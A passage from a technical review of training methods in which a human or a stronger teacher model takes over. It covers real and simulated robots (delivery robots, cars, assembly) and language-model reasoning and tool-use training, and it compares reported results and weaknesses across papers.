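Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early on, because the critic then overestimates the value of the states along the way and training becomes unstable. They recommend making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. Their own corrections, however, were long and infrequent at first and became shorter as the policy improved.

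In later experiments, OHP-RL far outperformed HIL-SERL on the sandbag task, and UniIntervene needed much less human control than HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL's perfect scores therefore depend on the task and set-up.

HIL-SERL also trains a new policy for every task, whereas *ROVE* used human corrections to improve an existing vision-language-action model. Luo and colleagues suggest running trained HIL-SERL policies to produce training data for large models. A single-task policy that rarely fails could supply many good recordings without a human operator, but those recordings would contain few recoveries from serious mistakes.

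### Mobile robots in 15 minutes

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot with PVP4Real. This method uses PVP's critic and adds an imitation term to the policy's loss, which pulls the policy toward the human's actions. It uses no reward, and neither robot had any prior training.

The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 2.5 metres wide using a colour and depth camera, while people walked around it and sometimes straight into its path. Both robots also learned to follow a person across an empty car park at a distance of about 4 metres. In this task, a separate program located the person in the camera image, so the learner received only the position and size of a box around them.

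Training lasted 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about 7 minutes of supervision. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained a policy by behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving. The table shows some of the results, with 20 attempts per test.

| Robot | Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Drive down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot | Pass fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
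| Delivery robot | Pass a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot | Stop for a person who appears suddenly | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot | Follow a person who stops suddenly | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot | Follow a person who stops suddenly | 80% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot | Follow a person who turns sharply | 0% | 100% |

The cloned policy often got stuck facing a wall or made emergency stops for no reason. The sharp turn is the most striking result because nobody had demonstrated one in training. Peng and colleagues explain that a skilled driver rarely loses sight of the person, so the cloned policy had no examples of finding them again. With takeovers, the learner sometimes lost the person, and the supervisor showed it how to recover.

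However, the real-robot tests compared PVP4Real only with behaviour cloning, which is weak on small data sets. Without HG-DAgger or the original PVP in the comparison, we can't tell how much PVP4Real's critic contributed beyond the takeovers themselves. The tests were also short. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, which would be far too high for an emergency stop in a busy corridor.

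### A car on campus roads

After their MetaDrive experiments, Li and colleagues used H-DSAC to train a real vehicle at Tianjin University, again without a reward, on roads with pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A program converted the laser scanner's detections into 240 distances, the same format as in MetaDrive, and the learner also received the next 30 points on its route. The human could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

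Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which takes nearly 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues report about two. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then became rarer. After about 50,000 steps, the car met more pedestrians and traffic, and the takeover rate jumped before falling again. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete the route without help. The earlier fall in takeovers was therefore partly due to easy conditions, which is another reason not to treat the takeover rate as a measure of skill.

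In testing, the car completed the training route and drove on a second route. It stopped for a pedestrian, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. These tests show that a learner can acquire such skills on a real road in an afternoon. But Li and colleagues don't report the number of test drives, the number of collisions or near misses in training, or how any other method performed on the same roads. They conclude that training involved little danger, but the numbers behind that claim come from the simulator.

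### Assembly on a building site, in simulation

Some objects are too heavy or fragile for early practice on real hardware. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit prefabricated windows into openings with 2 mm of clearance on each side. A window at a slight angle can jam, and the robot may have to pull it back, pivot it and try again.

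The first of these movements takes the window further from its goal, so its benefit appears only several steps later. The policy therefore chooses short sequences of actions, and the critic evaluates each sequence as a whole. With five actions per sequence, information about a success 100 steps away reaches the start of the attempt in 20 updates instead of 100. The program also collects some experience with the starting policy before it resumes updating the networks, to make the change from recorded demonstrations to live practice more stable.

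In two experiments, the robot reached 100% success after three hours of training, with 12 minutes of installer supervision in the first and 15 in the second. It passed 95% after about half an hour in the first and about an hour and a half in the second. Jin and colleagues present the supervision times as a guide for planning how much supervision a site would need. If those times include only takeovers, an installer might also have to watch for the rest of the three hours. The simulation varied the friction and the starting positions, but real windows and walls will differ in other ways, so these results don't yet show that the method works on a building site.

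### Resets and delay

A simulator can reset a task instantly, but resetting a real robot's task takes time. The memory-card task took 90 minutes of training, of which its 32,000 steps account for only 53 minutes at ten steps a second. The rest includes resets, planned stops and computation. Luo and colleagues counted the card as inserted before its lock clicked shut so that the robot could easily pull it out again. For some other tasks, a person had to reset the objects by hand, and a takeover rate doesn't measure that work.

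Real robots also can't pause while a network trains. HIL-SERL runs practice and training as separate processes, so the arm keeps moving and receives an updated policy from time to time. PVP4Real updates its networks after every step, which is partly why its 7 minutes of supervision took up to 15 minutes in practice.

Delay in the controls affects both safety and the data. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second and the operator's correction arrives 0.6 seconds after a mistake. The robot travels 60 cm in that time. At five steps a second, the program also records three steps of the mistake before the correction. A method that treats steps without a takeover as approved would reinforce the mistake, and RLIF would penalise only the last of the three steps. Peng and colleagues list teleoperation delay among the obstacles to training on real robots, but they don't report how long it was in their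 experiments.

### Passing control back and forth

A simulated car can change its steering from one extreme to the other in a single step, but a sudden change on a real machine can shake the load or strain the motors. If the learner is moving a gripper to the right at 5 cm a second and the operator takes over and steers it left at the same speed, the commanded velocity changes by 10 cm a second at once.

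For most tasks in HIL-SERL, both the learner and the operator command movements relative to the gripper's current position, so the robot doesn't jump to a new pose when the operator takes over. The operator therefore doesn't have to match the robot's pose first, unlike the operator of the humanoid in *ROVE*.

The program could soften the change by blending the commands gradually, for example by moving the steering from +0.10 to −0.40 in five steps of 0.10. At ten steps a second, the full correction would arrive about half a second late, which may be acceptable for returning control to the learner but not for avoiding a pedestrian. The replay buffer should store the blended command.

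None of the robot studies described here reports the size of these jumps among its main results, so we don't know how much the jumps matter in practice.

### Preventing damage

The connectors on a solid-state drive can bend if the robot pushes too hard, and a human supervisor can't reliably prevent this. Even a quick operator needs a fifth of a second to react, and in that time a gripper moving at 5 cm a second travels another centimetre, which may be enough to damage the connectors.

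HIL-SERL relies on the arm's low-level controller instead. For tasks with contact, the controller makes the arm behave like a spring that pulls the gripper toward a target position. The force increases with the distance to the target, so limiting that distance limits the force. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm, for example, the force is at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Luo and colleagues say the controller has to be safe enough for the learner to explore with random actions.

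Their experiments without corrections used the same kind of robot and the same delicate tasks, which suggests that the controller prevented much of the damage and that the takeovers mainly made learning faster. The main results include only success rates and times, although the experiments also allowed a comparison of damage with and without takeovers. The evidence on damage is a remark that the computer still started after the robot assembled it. This shows that those components survived, but not how many accidents happened in training.

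A car is different because no limit on steering or braking can make it safe to hit a pedestrian. The human driver at Tianjin University was probably essential, but training the car without a supervisor for comparison would have been far too dangerous. Researchers could still report collisions, emergency stops and near misses per hour, and compare different supervisors or rules for switching control. Without such figures, we can conclude that people have trained real robots quickly under supervision, but we can't tell how much safer the supervision made the training.

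### Corrections without a human

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* keeps HIL-SERL's basic approach but replaces the human's corrections with a geometric rule. Its method, AutoSERL, records one demonstration as a series of gripper positions. A window of consecutive positions slides along this path, advancing one position at each step. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest position in the window, a motion planner moves it to within 5 mm of that position.

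Suppose the window spans 20 steps of the path. After 34 steps of practice, it covers positions 15 to 35. If the learner is still near position 10, it is too far behind, so the planner moves it forward. If the learner is already at position 45, it may also be more than 2 cm from the window, but AutoSERL doesn't pull the robot backward. The learner can therefore complete the task faster than the demonstration. In one plug-insertion test, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy took 54.

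A second rule deals with jams. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target object, the planner moves it back to a safe position and replays the part of the demonstration that leads to proper contact.

The next table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to succeed in 50 out of 50 test attempts. The last column gives the success rate of SERL, an earlier method without corrections, after the same training time as AutoSERL. HIL-SERL and SERL started with 20 demonstrations.

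| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) | SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 40% |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0% |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 12% |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0% |
| Open a drawer with a hook | 45 | 45 | 0% |

AutoSERL needed 154 minutes in total and HIL-SERL needed 237, so a simple automatic rule was at least as useful as a human on these tasks. The exact ratio between the times is less certain, because the table has no measure of variation and HIL-SERL's time depends on the operator. The researchers repeated AutoSERL's training only for the power plug, where success was at or near 100% in each of the five repeats.

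The conditions of this comparison suited AutoSERL. Each task always started from the same position, so a single recorded path was a reliable guide. AutoSERL also beat SERL in a separate test where the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm in each direction, but that test didn't include HIL-SERL. All six tasks also involved one held object and one target, and the gripper's position was a fairly good measure of the robot's progress. A loose timing belt is harder, because the gripper can be in the right place while the belt is not.

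AutoSERL still needs a person to record the demonstration and choose the safe position and the point of proper contact. In these experiments, a person also labelled each success by hand, whereas HIL-SERL uses a classifier for this. The two methods automate different parts of the human's work, so combining them might leave very little for a person to do on simple tasks.

Automated corrections can also do harm. When the researchers removed the rule for jams but kept the sliding window, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, apparently because the window guided the robot into positions where it got stuck. When they continued the corrections throughout training in the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They attribute the decline partly to reliance on the corrections and partly to false alarms when the robot was merely moving slowly.

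AutoSERL's safety depends on the demonstrated path staying clear of obstacles. Its rules use the gripper's position, so they would not detect a dropped part or a hand reaching into the workspace. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* reports no count of collisions in training, and acknowledges that a single path offers little help when a task can go wrong in many ways. A human can respond to a failure that nobody planned for, which is a good reason to keep one nearby even when a program makes the routine corrections.

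## Teacher takeovers in training language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the text before it. That text is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. A stronger model can act as the teacher by replacing a token or writing the next few paragraphs, and the learner then continues from the changed text. An action can also be a whole reasoning step or, for a model that uses tools such as a web browser, a whole turn. After such a turn, the next state includes the tool's output.

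A language model is easier to supervise than a driving policy. A program can stop the model at any token and return to an earlier one, and a wrong step in a maths problem causes no physical harm. Researchers mainly use takeovers to help the model learn faster or solve harder problems.

### Replacing single tokens

In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) had a teacher check every token. Their aim was *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one.

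1. The learner proposes five tokens.
2. The teacher computes its own probabilities at each of the five positions. It accepts a token that is among its 25 most likely.
3. At the first token that fails, the program draws a replacement from the teacher's probabilities and discards the rest of the block.
4. The learner proposes another block from the corrected text, and so on until the answer is complete.
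5. Training moves the learner's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position, whoever wrote the token there.

Suppose the text so far is "Anna has 2 boxes of 3 pens," and the learner proposes "so she has 5 pens". To keep the example short, suppose also that the teacher accepts a word only if it is among the teacher's three most likely next words.

| Learner proposes | Teacher's three most likely words | Text kept |
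|---|---|---|
| so | so, which, and | so |
| she | Anna, she, that | she |
| has | has, owns, now | has |
| 5 | 6, a, six | 6 |
| pens | – | discarded |

The learner continues from "so she has 6". The text keeps the learner's "she", although the teacher would more often have written "Anna", so it stays close to what the learner would write by itself.

With the real limit of 25, the rule might well accept the 5, because every digit could be among the teacher's 25 most likely tokens even when the teacher gives the 6 almost all the probability. EGPO's likelihood rule uses probability instead of rank, so it could reject the 5. Xu and colleagues' rule is probably better at removing nonsense than at removing wrong answers.

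The method is distillation rather than reinforcement learning, because it has no reward and the program never checks how many pens Anna has. But later methods also build training text from both models' writing.

In the main experiments, a 2-billion-parameter learner trained on about 1,000 examples per task under a 7-billion-parameter teacher. It then solved 29.1% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 25.3% for a learner trained only on text it wrote itself and 22.5% for one trained on reference answers. In translation from Assamese to English, the takeovers raised a quality score from 36.1 to 75.3. A learner writing alone could get badly stuck. For example, one training sample from an even smaller learner repeats "in the past" dozens of times. A teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to continuing such text.

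The advantage of takeovers nearly disappeared when the learner was first trained on reference answers. Translation scores were then 75.0 with takeovers and 74.6 without. Takeovers helped this learner most when it couldn't yet write a usable answer.

### When every attempt fails

Many reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the learner attempt each problem several times, often eight. The *advantage* of an attempt is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

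If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage before the division is 0.875 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the learner gets no guidance from the reward. This happened with nearly half the problems when Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model in *BREAD*.

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce LUFFY, which replaces one of the learner's eight attempts at a problem with a complete, correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The teacher's solution has an advantage of 0.875 when the learner's seven remaining attempts all fail, but only 0.125 when six of them succeed, so the teacher's influence shrinks as the learner improves.

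LUFFY's teacher writes its solutions from the first token to the last, so they never start from one of the learner's mistakes. They are demonstrations, like those in behaviour cloning, rather than takeovers in the sense used for driving.

The teacher's tokens are also off-policy data. The usual correction weights each token by the learner's probability divided by the teacher's, the same ratio that SRATRL uses. LUFFY sets the teacher's probability to 1, partly because the two models may divide text into tokens differently, so the weight is just the learner's probability $p$. The size of the update is then roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 when $p = 0.01$, so the learner would mostly reinforce what it already tends to write.

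Yan and colleagues therefore replace $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the size of the update to

$$\frac{0.1}{(p+0.1)^2}\;p(1-p).$$

The familiar token now gets 0.07 and the unfamiliar one 0.08, so the learner no longer neglects steps that are new to it.

On six maths tests, a LUFFY learner with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.1%, compared with 45.5% for one trained on its own attempts alone. On three tests outside maths, the averages were 57.8% and 57.3%. Yan and colleagues also report gains of 6.4 and 6.2 points over methods from earlier papers. When a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on hard problems, its reward fell to zero if it learned from its own attempts alone but kept rising with LUFFY.

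### A faulty comparison

A simpler method is to train the model to copy the teacher's solutions first and start reinforcement learning afterwards. Yan and colleagues reported 48.2% for this approach, slightly below LUFFY. However, Limozin, Durech and colleagues found two faults in the software used for the copying stage (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The more serious one discarded all but the first part of each batch before the network was updated.

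With both faults corrected, copying followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% over three runs. A shortened version scored 55.6% using about half as much computation as LUFFY. With Llama, the full version averaged 43.7% on five maths tests, compared with 14.4% for LUFFY.

The main fault did not affect LUFFY's own training or its comparison with reinforcement learning on the learner's own attempts alone. But when Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY once, it scored 46.3%, less than one point above Yan and colleagues' figure for that baseline. This makes LUFFY's gain less certain, though it doesn't prove the gain was an accident, because the two figures come from different software.

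Copying works much better here than behaviour cloning did in most of the driving experiments. One likely reason is the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns from its own mistakes. Limozin and colleagues accept that mixing in teacher text after a proper copying stage might still help, but they didn't test this.

### Giving the learner a head start

BREAD uses only the beginning of an expert's solution, and only when all the learner's own attempts fail. It divides the solution into ten parts and gives the learner the first half as a hint. It then shortens the hint if all the new attempts succeed and lengthens it if they all fail. It stops adjusting the hint when some attempts succeed and some fail.

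If a learner gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If a hint covers the first seven steps, the learner will succeed once in eight attempts, which is frequent enough to learn from.

The hint counts as part of the question, and the loss includes only the learner's own tokens, so the expert's tokens don't need to be weighted. But with the hint, the learner still practises from a position it might never reach alone.

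| Learner | Test | GRPO alone | Copying, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 59.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | MATH | 68.1% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | NuminaMath | 34.7% | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | NuminaMath | 47.5% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

BREAD beat GRPO alone by 1.4 to 19.8 points. It clearly beat copying only on NuminaMath, the harder set, where copying harmed the smaller learner. Zhang and colleagues think the expert's solutions were too complex for small models to imitate. On NuminaMath, BREAD used the expert for 37% of the samples and matched the best competing method's accuracy in a quarter of the training steps.

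### Taking over in the middle

*PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a takeover in driving. In two of every eight attempts, the learner writes 512 tokens, the teacher continues for up to 4,096 (8,192 in maths), and the learner finishes. The teacher takes over at a fixed point, whether or not the learner has made a mistake.

The learner trains on the reward for the whole attempt. In the published formula, this loss treats the teacher's tokens as if the learner had written them. A second loss pulls the learner's probabilities toward the teacher's in the section the teacher wrote, and its weight falls to zero over training.

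Yang and colleagues tested PIVOT on hard maths problems and three kinds of logic puzzle that the untrained learner almost never solved. They also tested POPE, which resembles BREAD but in these tests used openings of up to a fixed length. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts.

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's own attempts alone | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 20.7 |
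| LUFFY | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| POPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 39.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| PIVOT | 72.9 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 23.1 |

POPE's learner still failed at Survo puzzles when every opening came from a correct solution. It solved 59% of them when Yang and colleagues added a loss that trained it to write the openings itself. Without that loss, the learner apparently practised finishing puzzles from openings it was given, but had to start them itself in the test. BREAD has the same weakness in principle, though it shortens its hints as the learner improves.

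PIVOT had a large lead on the puzzles, but in maths it was only 2.4 points better than training on the learner's own attempts. The copying baseline may also be weak, since it used only 5,000 teacher solutions. The table doesn't report variation between training runs.

Further tests varied the takeovers. On Minesweeper, success was 14.8% when the teacher wrote the opening, 19.3% when it took over after 512 tokens and 12.5% when it took over after 2,048. Late takeovers often left too few tokens to finish within the length limit. Results were worse when the teacher wrote the 512-token opening instead of the learner, which supports DAgger's argument that corrections should start from the learner's own states.

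Long takeovers worked better than short ones, the opposite of HACO's result. When about 8,000 teacher tokens per problem were split among eight takeovers instead of two, success on Survo fell from 50.7% to 33.5%. This may be because a line of reasoning can be useless until it reaches a conclusion, whereas a steering correction can be complete within a second. If the group stayed at eight attempts per problem, the version with eight takeovers had no unassisted attempts, which could also explain some of the fall.

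A stronger teacher, with 30 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, raised Minesweeper success from 19.3% to 40.1%.

A teacher takeover can help even if it lasts only one token. *TISD* (2026) replaced one token in failed attempts with the teacher's choice and let the learner rewrite everything after it. A learner with 8 billion parameters then succeeded in 9.9% of cases, compared with 1.7% when it kept its original token and rewrote the rest. A learner with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded in 1.5% of cases either way, so a learner may need some skill before it can use a brief correction.

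The learner may not need to write much after a takeover either. In *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026), the version with the shortest continuations (about 2,400 tokens per attempt) scored highest, at 16.7%, and took less time to train.

### Models that use tools

A tool-using model works in turns, such as clicking a link and then reading the new page, so a teacher can take over for whole turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the learner starts a task, and an expert takes over at a random step and completes it. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) also has the teacher continue from the learner's partial attempts, and collects new attempts as the learner changes. The learner trains only on the teacher's text, so the method works without access to the teacher's probabilities.

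*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) has the teacher write each turn with probability $\beta$, as in DAgger. *UOPD* (2026) instead looks for learner actions to which the teacher assigns low probability, much like EGPO. Replacing one such action improved task success more than replacing a random one, and the learner returned less often to states it had left.

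*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DASH-OPD, a method that adds up disagreement over several turns before the teacher takes over. Like ThriftyDAgger, it has separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The survey also notes that weighting the teacher's actions doesn't undo the changes those actions made to the history, a limit that also applies to SRATRL's weighting.

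These models can do damage during training, for example by deleting a file or sending a message, so a takeover could prevent harm as it does in a car. But the results above are success rates, test scores and training costs, which don't measure that benefit.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) studies safety in a tool-using model, but without takeovers. Its teacher, GPT-5.2, received written safety rules and carried out tasks on the web. The learner then trained on 2,673 recorded steps from 24 tasks without seeing the rules. This is behaviour cloning, so it can't show whether takeovers would make training safer. To find out, researchers would have to compare the number of harmful actions carried out during training with and without a teacher who can take over.
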